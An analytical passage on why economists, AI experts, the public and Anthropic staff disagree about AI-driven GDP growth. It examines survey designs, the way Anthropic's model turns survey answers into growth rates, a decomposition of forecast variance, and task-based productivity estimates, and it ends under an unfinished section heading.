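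Karger and colleagues' checks can't show how much seeing past data anchored the answers. They compared the results with and without weights, before and after removing contradictory answers, and against LEAP's sample. Everyone in these comparisons had seen past data, so anchoring would affect both sides equally. Only a survey that hid the chart from some respondents could measure its effect.

The forecasts could be right even if the chart of past growth had a large effect on them, because past growth is useful evidence. US growth has changed slowly for a long time, and the superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy, relied on past growth most. The chart makes forecasts more sensible, but it also makes different people's forecasts more alike. An AI researcher who has never thought about GDP may expect AI to change almost everything and still forecast growth of 2.5% or 3%, because that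 is what growth has been.

### The ceiling at 10%

When Karger and colleagues pooled each group's forecasts to measure disagreement, they counted any growth above 10% as 10%, which can greatly shrink the measured spread. If nine forecasters are certain of 2.5% growth and one is certain of 30%, the standard deviation of their forecasts is 8.25 percentage points. With the 30% counted as 10%, it falls to 2.25 points, about what Karger and colleagues found in both economists' and AI experts' forecasts for the late 2040s. So a standard deviation of that size reveals little about how much growth the optimists expect.

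The survey's 10% ceiling on growth forecasts affected more than one or two answers. Under rapid AI progress, a quarter of the AI experts gave a best guess of at least 10% growth for the late 2040s, while three-quarters of the economists gave 4.5% or less. The 90th percentile of the AI experts' combined distribution was exactly 10% because of the ceiling. The finding that opinions differ more within the groups than between them therefore holds for moderate forecasts, but we can't learn much from it about people who expect explosive growth. The ceiling doesn't affect the medians, which would be the same however far the highest forecasts exceeded 10%.

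### Anthropic's survey of the public and its own staff

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) instead asked about separate steps through which AI could affect the economy, then used a model to calculate the growth each person's answers implied. The five authors include Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia.

According to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults online from 11 to 23 August 2026. Anthropic asked its employees mostly the same questions from 9 to 12 August, and 1,334 people from all departments replied. Half of the adults answered questions about 2027 and half about 2030, while all of the employees answered questions about 2030.

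The questions covered when AI will be able to do each of eight mental tasks as well as a skilled professional, how widely people will use it, how much of the work it will do by itself, how much time it will save, and how long displaced workers will need to find a new job. The eight tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
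|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 (average) | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

(The second and third rows cover only adults who have jobs, and the last row only adults who use AI at work.)

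Sacher and colleagues found that the public and AI company staff largely agreed about what AI can do today. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that the staff's more dramatic expectations came from their beliefs about AI rather than from an unusual theory of the labor market. The comparison does not provide evidence about economists.

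### How the model turns answers into growth

The same five people had built the model a month earlier in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). It treats the economy as a very large number of single pieces of work, such as one review of one contract. AI can affect only work in "cognitive" occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs. The model stops in 2030, largely because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

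A respondent's answers about the eight tasks determine how much of this work AI could do. The answer about adoption determines how much of it people do with AI. For example, AI might be used in half of all contract reviews while lawyers do the other half as before. The answer about time saved determines how much cheaper the work done with AI becomes, and the answer about autonomy determines how much of that work AI does alone and how much it helps a worker do. Where AI works alone, capital replaces labor, and the answer about new jobs matters because the worker has to find something else to do.

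Korinek and colleagues add up all the pieces of work with this function:

Y = (Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) × yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, yᵢ is the amount of work of type i done, and ωᵢ is its initial share of spending. σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. The researchers set it to 0.5, which means not very easily. If contract reviews become almost free, for example, the economy still needs nurses and builders, because more reviews can't easily replace their work.

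A simplified version shows how the answers combine. Suppose that labor is the only resource, that AI is used for a share s of all work, and that each of these pieces of work then costs a fraction c of what it did before. With σ at 0.5, the same amount of labor produces

1 / (1 − s + s√c)²

times as much as before. The table gives the rise in output for two levels of use and two amounts of time saved.

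| | Work takes half the time | Work takes a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI used for 20% of all work | 12.8% | 23.5% |
| AI used for 40% of all work | 28.3% | 56.3% |

Doubling the use of AI roughly doubles the gain, and so does halving the time again. A person who gives the more optimistic answer to both questions gets more than four times the gain. Two groups' growth figures can therefore differ much more than their answers to any one question. But the formula also limits the gain. If AI did 20% of all work at no cost, output would rise by only 56%, because the other 80% would be as expensive as before.

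The full model also includes research and capital, which both affect growth. AI speeds up research, but physical work in laboratories limits the gain, so faster research raises labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the most extreme scenario. AI that works alone also needs capital, mostly computers. If companies can't easily get more capital, its price rises and output grows less.

The results of Korinek and colleagues' model depend heavily on how easily they assume the economy can add capital. In their extreme scenario, AI makes GDP 32% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be. If capital responds half as strongly and the assumptions about AI and its users stay the same, the gain falls to 21.3%, according to The State of AI, a newsletter that examined the paper's alternative runs. However, Anthropic says that more than one economist who reviewed the model thought it might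 underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

### The implied growth rates

When the researchers ran each person's answers through the model, the median projected growth rate for US GDP in 2030 was 5.4% for adults and 17.1% for Anthropic staff, PyTorchKR reports. Differences in beliefs about time saved contributed most to the gap. Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September and got a similar median of 5.6%.

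The figure for adults also fits the result the team published in September. For that result, the team entered the public's median answers into the model, instead of each person's, and got something close to its middle scenario, in which growth is about twice its normal rate. The figure for staff is more surprising because it is above the 15% that the team gives for its extreme scenario, which some reviewers considered more a thought experiment than a real possibility.

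The staff answered questions about tasks, time and jobs, and the model calculated the 17.1% growth figure from their answers. But DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026), a short machine-written news item, presents 17.1% as the staff's own estimate of growth, and readers could easily take it as comparable to the forecasts in Karger and colleagues' survey. An employee who saw the number might reject it and change their earlier answers, or might decide that the model had left something out.

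The calculation also leaves out some respondents. About 5,500 adults were asked about 2030, but only 3,259 answered every question the calculation uses. Among staff, 1,093 of 1,334 did. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of adults chose "don't know." People with no opinion about AI probably use it less and might expect less from it. In the worst case, if every excluded adult would have had an implied growth rate below 5.4%, that figure would be near the 70th percentile of all the adults asked rather than the median.

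### Direct and implied forecasts compared

When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth in the late 2020s, the median answer was 2.4%. Putting the public's beliefs about AI into Anthropic's model gives 5.4%. People may expect AI to do things that would more than double growth without realizing what this means for GDP.

Much of the difference arises because the two numbers cover different years. Karger and colleagues asked for average growth from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030. Anthropic's figure is for 2030 alone, and in its model almost all of AI's effect comes after 2027. We can estimate the model's average growth for the earlier period. According to Anthropic, the typical adult's answers make GDP in 2030 about 10% higher than it would be without AI. If the economy would have grown by 2% a year without AI, growth of 5.4% in 2030 would by itself make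 GDP about 3.3% higher, so GDP would already be about 6.5% higher in 2029. Growth from 2025 to 2029 would then average about 3.3% a year instead of 2%.

For roughly the same years, the figures are 2.4% and 3.3%. Timing seems to explain about two-thirds of the difference, though this estimate is rough because it combines typical values from separate results.

In the model's most extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% in 2030 and GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but the same adjustment gives average growth of only about 5.3% in 2025–2029. The answers from Anthropic's staff would presumably convert to an average at least that high. The AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey had a median of 2.5% for the same period, and three-quarters of them expected 3.2% or less, so a wide gap remains even after the adjustment.

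Differences in sampling and timing could explain the rest of the public's gap. Morning Consult's results are weighted to match the US adult population, while Karger and colleagues used a smaller, unweighted sample of 401 people from another online panel, only 261 of whom gave usable growth forecasts for both periods. The Anthropic survey also took place at least five months later, after further progress in AI.

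The direct forecast also includes the risks of recessions, financial crises, political reactions and catastrophes, which Korinek and colleagues leave out of the model. Someone who thinks AI will save a great deal of time, but that a crash or a trade war is likely, should forecast lower growth than the model does, and their two answers would still be consistent.

Finally, people may not have a view about GDP. Most workers can say how long a report takes them with and without AI, but few could say how a million such savings add up. For them, a model may be a better guide to what their beliefs imply than their own guess, especially if they took that guess from a chart. But the model's output depends on the modelers' assumptions about capital and how tasks fit together, as well as on the respondent's beliefs about AI. An economist who rejects those assumptions could give the same five answers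 as an Anthropic engineer and still expect much slower growth.

A rough version of the same exercise produces no such gap for economists. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected the share of working hours with generative AI to rise from about 3% in 2024 to 10% in 2030. If AI halves the time needed for that work, output rises by 4.3% over those six years under the simplified formula, or 0.7% a year. Adding the 2.0% that the economists expected if AI progress was slow gives 2.7%, close to their direct forecast of 2.5%. Their forecast therefore looks like a reasonable consequence of their beliefs about adoption, and not only a copy of the chart. Someone who expected AI to spread much faster could get a much higher number from the same arithmetic.

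### Staff as a sample

Anthropic's survey has 1,334 respondents, about fifty times as many people from AI companies as Karger and colleagues' survey. Its results suggest that the small samples in other surveys may have missed a large group of very optimistic people. But the respondents all work for one company, whose leaders have long predicted rapid progress. People who share that expectation are more likely to apply for a job there, and those who stay hear it from colleagues every day. Many probably also own shares whose value depends on rapid progress.

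Another reason for caution is that Anthropic sells AI and so benefits when people believe that AI will transform the economy. According to the paper, the staff's answers are neither company plans nor official forecasts. The survey covered all departments, so it also includes lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, who may know about AI research only second-hand.

According to PyTorchKR, the authors chose the staff because people who build and use frontier AI every day can show how those closest to the technology see the future. Peter McCrory, one of the authors, says the company's use of AI is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy's, DoNews reports. If that is right, the public's answers should move toward the staff's by about early 2028.

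The answers about time saved, which contribute most to the staff's high growth figure, are the hardest to extend to everyone else. An engineer at Anthropic who finishes a programming task in a quarter of the time is reporting on work that AI does unusually well, at a company organized around using it. The model applies that saving to cognitive work throughout the country, including in schools, courts and insurance offices. These workplaces may be eighteen months behind Anthropic, or they may do work where AI will never save as much time.

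The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismissed predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). They pointed out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would require growth of 16.6% a year. The staff's median of 17.1% is slightly higher. Anthropic's model reaches growth this high for a single year and does not cover the next, so it doesn't show whether such growth could last.

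## Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

Two people can forecast very different economic growth because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to an economy. The economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that disagreement about AI's capabilities matters most. Karger and colleagues tested this idea on answers from their survey and reached the opposite conclusion. However, the two studies cover different people, and Cunningham's covers a much wider range of forecasts.

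### Cunningham's collection of public forecasts

In early October 2025, Cunningham's *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* listed topics that had kept coming up at the Curve, an AI conference, starting with the need for more forecasts of AI's economic impact. Two weeks later, Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* compared growth forecasts that AI insiders and economists had already made public. The insiders' forecasts were mostly between 3% and 30% a year, and the economists' were mostly below 3%.

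Dario Amodei's prediction of 10% to 15% growth is near the middle of the insiders' range, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 30% or more is at the top. Other well-known predictions from the industry don't include a growth rate. For example, Karger and colleagues cite Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear while wealth grows as never before, which could mean growth of 5% or 50%.

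Public statements are not a representative sample of either profession, because an AI engineer who expects 30% growth has much more reason to write an essay about it than one who expects 2.5%. The median AI expert in Karger and colleagues' survey expected 3.0% growth in the late 2040s, which is at the bottom of the insiders' range.

The division by profession also has exceptions. Ege Erdil, who led the work on Epoch AI's model, does not personally expect its 30% growth so soon. Among economists, Anton Korinek's 2024 paper with Donghyun Suh has growth rising to about 18% a year, and Ben Moll and Alex Imas's baseline of 4% to 5% is also above the usual range.

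Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's explanation for the gap, which is that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." By economics he meant AI's current economic impact, how fast people adopt it, and how easily its services can replace human ones. He thought forecasters disagreed much less about these than about how fast AI would improve.

### What the published forecasts assume about AI

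The longer version of Cunningham's list includes each forecast's assumptions, which give his explanation a good deal of support because the low forecasts mostly assume a much weaker technology than the high ones. The table includes a 2023 essay by Korinek, Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson.

| Forecast | What AI does in it | Annual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Profitably takes over 4.6% of tasks within ten years | 0.07 points added |
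| Goldman Sachs | Does many office tasks of low or middling difficulty, but no outdoor or physical work | 1.5 points added |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | Makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and speeds up innovation | 2.8 points added |
| Korinek and Suh | Can do all work within 20 years | 18% in total |
| Epoch AI's model | Can do most tasks within 20 years | 30% in total |

Korinek co-wrote two of these forecasts, published less than a year apart. In the first, AI helps people think and write, which makes the economy 18% more productive over ten years, or about 1.7% a year, and faster innovation adds another percentage point. In the second, machines eventually do everything. Korinek presumably did not change his mind about how economies work between the two papers. They differ mainly in the AI they assume, although their models differ too.

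The low forecasts are also less independent than they look, because they share an estimate that companies could profitably automate 23% of the tasks exposed to AI. Acemoglu took this estimate from earlier research, and the International Monetary Fund's forecast for Europe and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast for the United States also use it. If it is too low, all three forecasts are too low.

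We can also use these forecasts to check how much disagreement would remain if everyone made the same assumptions about AI. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI takes over by the cost saving on each one. He estimates that 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that AI will take over 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of the labor cost of these tasks, and labor is a little over half of their total cost, so productivity rises by about 0.7% over ten years.

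If AI took over 40% of all tasks instead, the same calculation would give a gain of about 6% over ten years, or 0.6 points a year. If AI also did the work for free, the gain would be about 2 points a year. Yet in one result that Cunningham quotes from Epoch AI's model, the world economy is growing by 12% a year by the time AI does 40% of tasks.

With the same share of tasks automated, Acemoglu's formula gives a gain of at most 2 points, while the other model gives growth of 12%. The comparison is rough, because the formula is meant for small changes and the two models count tasks differently. But most of the difference must come from the economics, such as whether companies can keep adding AI workers and what they do with the extra output. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that adding obstacles to the model, such as labor market friction and nervous investors, slowed growth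 less than the team had expected. Even so, it recommends only moderate confidence in very fast growth.

The gap between the lowest and highest published forecasts reaches nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Closer agreement about AI would narrow the gap considerably, but the models would still produce different forecasts.

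### Splitting the spread into four parts

Published forecasts usually make a single assumption about AI, so readers can't tell what the forecasters would expect under a different one. Karger and colleagues could separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy because each respondent gave a probability and a growth forecast for every AI scenario.

Their method starts from the law of total variance. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. If Y is growth and R is the scenario that comes true, then

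Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R)] + Var(E[Y | R])

where E means an average and the vertical bar means "given." The first term is how much growth varies within a scenario, averaged over the scenarios. The second is how much average growth differs from one scenario to another.

Karger and colleagues then split both terms again by forecaster, written as I:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I])

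In order, the four terms measure:

- **Individual uncertainty within a scenario.** An economist who is told that AI progress will be rapid may expect growth of 3% but think that 1% or 6% is quite possible.
- **Disagreement within a scenario.** One economist expects growth of 3% after rapid progress, and another expects 5%.
- **Individual uncertainty across scenarios.** A forecaster doesn't know which scenario will come true, and growth depends on it.
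- **Disagreement about which scenario will occur.** One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and another gives it 10%.

If Cunningham's explanation held for the people in the survey, the fourth part would be larger than the second.

Karger and colleagues got these numbers by fitting a normal distribution (a bell curve) to each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth. Respondents had given only a best guess for the slow and moderate scenarios, so the researchers combined those two scenarios and worked out each person's distribution for the combined scenario from their unconditional and rapid-scenario forecasts.

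### An example with two forecasters

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters, A and B.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Forecasters A and B are both fairly sure of their growth forecasts for each scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points if AI progress is rapid and 0.6 points otherwise. Overall, A expects growth of 4.4% and B expects about 2.8%, mainly because they disagree about AI progress.

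In the decomposition, disagreement about which scenario will occur makes up 11% of the total variance, and disagreement within a scenario only 3.1%. Individual uncertainty across scenarios accounts for 78%, because neither forecaster knows whether growth will be around 2% or around 7%. The remaining 7.8% is individual uncertainty within a scenario. The method can therefore detect the pattern Cunningham described when it is present.

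The 11% is easy to check, because the fourth part of the formula simplifies to

Var(p) × d²

where p is a forecaster's probability of rapid progress and d is the difference in average growth between the two scenarios. The probabilities of 40% and 10% are each 0.15 away from their mean, so Var(p) is 0.0225. Average growth is 7.6% in the rapid scenario, where A counts four times as much as B because A thinks it four times as likely. In the other scenario it is 2.24%. This makes d about 5.4 and the fourth part about 0.65, out of a total variance of 6.05.

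Disagreement about AI progress thus adds a lot to the variance in growth forecasts only if people disagree about how likely rapid progress is and also think it would change growth a lot. This part of the variance depends on the square of d, the effect of rapid progress on growth, so doubling d quadruples it even if nobody's view of AI changes.

### Results for economists and AI experts

The table shows how Karger and colleagues' results divide for both groups. Each row adds up to 100%, apart from rounding.

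| | Individual uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Individual uncertainty across scenarios | Disagreement about which scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth 2025–2029 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Economists, growth 2045–2049 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Economists, participation 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| AI experts, growth 2025–2029 | 79.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
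| AI experts, growth 2045–2049 | 65.1% | 31.1% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| AI experts, participation 2050 | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

Most of the variance in economists' growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty, which is several times as large as the differences between economists. Among those differences, disagreement about growth within a given scenario is about fifty times as large as disagreement about which scenario will occur.

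The economists' total standard deviation for growth in the late 2020s is 1.49 percentage points. Disagreement about growth within a scenario has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities has one of less than 0.1 points.

Both groups disagree most about labor force participation in 2050. Among AI experts, 61.7% of the variance comes from disagreement within a scenario. That disagreement has a standard deviation of more than 5 percentage points, equivalent to over 13 million people in today's adult population. AI experts evidently disagree about how AI will affect jobs even when they consider the same scenario.

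Karger and colleagues also compared economists who gave rapid AI progress more than the median probability with those who did not. The first group's median growth forecast for the late 2040s was 3.0% and the second group's was 2.5%, though the two ranges overlapped heavily. Economists' beliefs about AI are therefore associated with their growth forecasts. The median AI expert and the median economist also differed by half a percentage point.

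### Why the probabilities matter so little

A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 20% or more, and another quarter gave it 6.7% or less. This difference barely affects their growth forecasts because they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth in the late 2020s.

Suppose growth will be 2.5% without rapid progress. For each of these two probabilities of rapid progress, the table shows the average growth a person would forecast if rapid progress adds 1 percentage point to growth and if it adds 15.

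| Chance of rapid progress | Rapid progress adds 1 point | Rapid progress adds 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 2.57% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 2.70% | 5.5% |
| Difference | 0.13 points | 2.0 points |

With the larger effect, the same disagreement about AI produces a difference of 2 points, which is four times the gap between the median economist and the median AI expert for the late 2040s. So whether beliefs about AI progress "drive" the disagreement depends on how much growth people expect from rapid progress.

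We estimate that disagreement about AI progress would matter as much as disagreement within a scenario if every economist expected rapid progress to add about 7 percentage points to growth. This assumes that the probabilities they gave each scenario and their other disagreements stayed the same. Amodei's forecast of 10% to 15% growth is 7.5 to 12.5 points above ordinary growth. Among people who expect effects that large, the dispute could well be mainly about AI, as Cunningham concluded.

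Karger and colleagues' result still holds for economists who think that even rapid progress would add only one point to growth, because their forecasts depend little on how fast they expect progress to be. But the result can't be applied to people who expect far more from the same technology.

### What counts as disagreement about effects

Karger and colleagues interpret disagreement within a scenario as disagreement about AI's economic effects, but some of it must be about other things. Two economists who both assume slow AI progress may expect different growth because they disagree about immigration, trade wars or an aging population.

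Most of the measured disagreement is about worlds in which AI has not progressed rapidly by 2030, according to a more detailed breakdown in the paper's appendix. Of the 16.1% for growth in the late 2020s, 10.5 percentage points come from the combined slow and moderate scenario and 5.6 from the rapid one. For participation in 2050, the combined scenario accounts for 32.2 of the 39.7 points.

Part of the reason is that economists consider worlds without rapid progress much more likely. After adjusting for this, they disagree more about growth if progress is rapid, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points compared with 0.5 points otherwise. If we assume, very strictly, that the ordinary amount of disagreement has nothing to do with AI, and count only the extra disagreement in the rapid scenario, it makes up about 4% of the total variance. This is a quarter of the published figure but still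 more than ten times 0.3%.

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI itself. Economists differ more about the probability of slow progress than of rapid progress, and the upper and lower quartiles of their estimates for slow progress are 43 percentage points apart. Their median growth forecasts are 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. Shifting 43 points of probability from slow to moderate progress would therefore raise expected growth by 0.43 × 0.6, or about 0.26 percentage points. That is twice the effect of the disagreement about rapid progress, but the method counts it as disagreement within the combined scenario.

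A spread of that size would account for one or two percent of the total variance. Under the strictest accounting, disagreement about effects would account for about 4% and disagreement about AI progress for up to about 2%. Karger and colleagues' conclusion still holds for growth in the late 2020s, but by a much smaller margin than 16.1% to 0.3%.

### Scenarios that stop in 2030

The 2050 results have a larger problem because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 and leave the next twenty years open. Two economists might both assume moderate progress by 2030, but one might expect AI to stall after that while the other expects machines to be able to do all human work by 2040. Their 2050 forecasts could differ greatly, and the method would count the entire difference as disagreement about economic effects.

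Disagreement within a scenario accounts for 11.6% of the variance in economists' participation forecasts for 2030 and 39.7% for 2050. The increase could reflect disagreement about how labor markets adjust over a long period or about AI in the 2030s and 2040s. The survey did not ask about AI progress after 2030, so the answers can't separate the two.

The forecasts for the late 2020s have the opposite problem, because much of the progress in the rapid scenario might come too late to affect them. This makes the forecasts differ little between scenarios, so beliefs about AI progress account for little of the variance. A survey that described AI in 2040 and asked about growth in the early 2040s would be a fairer test of Cunningham's claim.

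Respondents may also have understood the same scenario differently. Karger and colleagues point out that one person who assumes rapid progress may picture AI that only just meets the description, while another pictures AI far beyond it. Each scenario also covers both mental work and robotics. Karger and colleagues accept that such differences would weaken their case against Cunningham, but think the effect was small because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by expecting robotics to lag.

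That answer is reasonable for robotics but less convincing for the rapid scenario, which has no upper limit. Respondents who imagined something close to Aschenbrenner's view of AI would have had to use the same category as those who imagined a very good assistant with a robot body. Karger and colleagues say that their scenarios may not capture the most extreme beliefs in the industry.

### Forecasts that the method leaves out

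Karger and colleagues dropped some people's forecasts because their answers did not fit the calculation. If a person gives rapid progress a fairly high probability and expects it to change growth greatly, their overall forecast has to be wide enough to cover growth both with and without rapid progress. When it was too narrow, the calculation gave an impossible negative variance for the slow and moderate scenarios.

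For instance, a person might give rapid progress a 30% chance and expect growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The difference between the scenarios alone contributes a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 × 6², or about 7.6. If their forecast follows a bell curve, their 10th and 90th percentiles must be at least 7 percentage points apart. A person who answers 1% and 6%, a gap of only 5 points, is excluded.

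For growth in the late 2020s, the researchers dropped 22% of the AI experts' forecasts and 7% of the economists'. For the late 2040s, they dropped 12.5% of the AI experts' and 15.6% of the economists'. A forecast can be dropped because the person was careless, or because a bell curve poorly describes the expectations of someone who foresees either ordinary growth or a boom. In both cases, the people most likely to have their forecasts dropped are those whose growth forecasts depend heavily on AI progress. Dropping these forecasts, and counting growth above 10% as 10%, probably makes disagreement about AI look less important than it is.

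### Exchanging beliefs between the professions

The decomposition measures disagreement among economists and among AI experts separately, so it doesn't measure the difference between the two groups. Karger and colleagues also ran it on everyone together. Disagreement within a scenario then made up 26.3% of the variance in growth for the late 2040s, compared with 19.4% for economists alone and 31.1% for AI experts alone. Comparing the total variances suggests that only about 1% to 2% of the combined variance comes from the difference between the two professions' averages.

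A simpler way to break down that small difference is to combine either group's growth forecasts with either group's average probabilities for the scenarios. For the late 2040s, the economists' median growth forecasts were 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.5% in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. The AI experts' were 2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3%.

| | Economists' probabilities | AI experts' probabilities |
|---|---|---|
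| Economists' growth forecasts | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| AI experts' growth forecasts | 3.6% | 3.7% |

Adopting the AI experts' probabilities for the scenarios would hardly change economists' expected growth, but adopting the AI experts' growth forecasts for each scenario would raise it by a full percentage point. (These figures combine medians from separate answers, so the 3.7% is higher than the AI experts' actual median of 3.0%.) On these numbers, almost none of the gap between the professions comes from beliefs about AI progress up to 2030.

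LEAP's economists, who gave the rapid scenario a higher figure but forecast nearly the same growth, are further evidence for this.

The AI experts expected 0.6 percentage points more growth than the economists even when they assumed slow progress. They may think that weak AI is more useful than economists do. Or they may think that much better AI would still arrive in the 2030s if progress were slow until 2030, which would be a disagreement about AI.

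### How far both conclusions can be right

Cunningham was explaining a range from less than 0.1 to 30 percentage points, while Karger and colleagues were explaining differences of a point or two. Over the wider range, beliefs about AI and beliefs about economics multiply each other's effects, so the gap doesn't divide neatly between them.

Suppose an economist gives rapid AI progress a 20% chance and expects it to add 1 percentage point to growth of 2.5%. The economist's average forecast is then 2.7%. An optimist who gives rapid progress a 90% chance and expects it to add 15 points has an average forecast of 16%. If the economist adopted only the optimist's view of AI progress, the economist's forecast would rise to 3.4%. Adopting only the optimist's view of the economic effects would raise it to 5.5%. Either change alone would leave the two forecasts more than ten points apart.

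Cunningham is therefore right that many low published forecasts assume much weaker AI than the high ones, and that people who expect large effects can disagree widely because they expect different AI progress. Anthropic's survey supports this for the public and the company's staff, who linked the automation of their own work to unemployment in similar ways. But his claim doesn't hold for the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed. Even assuming AI that surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, their median forecast was only 3.5%.

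Even some of the people who take explosive growth most seriously are unsure about the economics. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labor. That condition removes most of the uncertainty about AI, so the remaining uncertainty is largely about economics.

To settle how much of the dispute at the extremes is about AI, a survey would have to ask economists how fast the economy would grow once machines could do every job more cheaply than people. Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario does not include such machines. If most economists answered 15% or more, their low forecasts would mainly reflect doubts that such machines are coming. If they answered 4%, they would still be far from Amodei and Aschenbrenner on growth, even if everyone agreed on when human-level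 AI would arrive.

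## Economic reasons for expecting slow or fast growth from capable AI

Economists and AI experts disagree about growth even when they assume the same AI progress. In Karger and colleagues' survey, assuming rapid rather than slow AI progress added 1.5 percentage points to the median economist's growth forecast for the late 2040s and 2.7 points to the median AI expert's.

Yet in their written explanations, both groups named broadly the same obstacles: slow adoption, demographics, politics, and limits on energy and chips. The two professions must therefore weigh these obstacles differently or disagree about how growth works. Some company leaders also expect delays. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to keep improving very fast but to spread more slowly than most people assume, according to Fortune.

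### Headwinds, delays and shortages

An aging population lowers economic growth by about the same amount whether AI progress is slow or rapid. Labor has a weight of 0.7 in the growth-accounting formula, so if the workforce stops growing instead of growing by 0.5% a year, output growth falls by 0.35 percentage points. Aging can therefore explain why an economist's overall growth forecast is low, but not why the economist expects rapid AI progress to add so little.

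Slow adoption can explain why an economist who expects AI to double national income might still forecast annual growth of less than 4%. The growth rate depends on how many years the gain takes to arrive. Suppose that AI will eventually make output twice as large as it would otherwise be. If the gain arrives over 10 years, it adds 7.2 percentage points to annual growth. Over 20 years it adds 3.5 points, and over 40 years it adds 1.7.

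However, delays in adoption are a less convincing reason to forecast low growth for the late 2040s. Gains that companies miss in the early 2030s should come later, and might even make growth fastest in the 2040s. The median economist forecast 3.5% growth for the late 2040s if AI progresses rapidly. Someone who forecasts this must think either that adoption takes many decades or that the total gain is limited.

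Shortages of energy and chips limit how much AI the economy can run at once. They matter most for forecasts in which the number of AI workers multiplies quickly, since each one needs hardware and electricity. It is hard to predict how long the shortages would last, because high prices encourage companies to build more power plants and chip factories.

### A formula for the total gain

Economists who want to put a number on AI's total effect often start from a simple formula:

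productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

If a company spends 10% of its budget on bookkeeping and AI makes bookkeeping 30% cheaper, the company can produce the same output for 3% less. If the same were true of the whole economy, total factor productivity (TFP) would rise by about 3%.

Daron Acemoglu's low estimate comes from a four-input version of this formula. In 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same version with different numbers. The table uses figures from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

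| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of the value of these tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but Aghion and Bunel's are all higher, and the differences multiply to a factor of ten. Their result adds almost 0.7 points to growth each year, about as much as computers and the internet arguably added in the late 1990s. Acemoglu's would be hard to notice in the statistics. (By a similar calculation, Korinek and colleagues' scenarios give gains of 0.7% to 13.4% over six years.)

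Most of this gap comes from different assumptions about AI. How many tasks it can do, and how cheaply, are largely technical questions, and people who assume the same AI should give similar answers. Whether a company would find automation worthwhile is more of an economic question. Using Aghion and Bunel's answer to that question alone would raise Acemoglu's estimated gain from 0.66% to about 1.4% over ten years. That change is too small to explain why one person expects 3% growth from very capable AI and another expects 30%.

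The larger economic disagreements are about two effects the formula leaves out. First, as a task gets cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further savings matter less. Second, the economy can invest its gains in more machines and research, which raises output again.

### One cheap task and one expensive one

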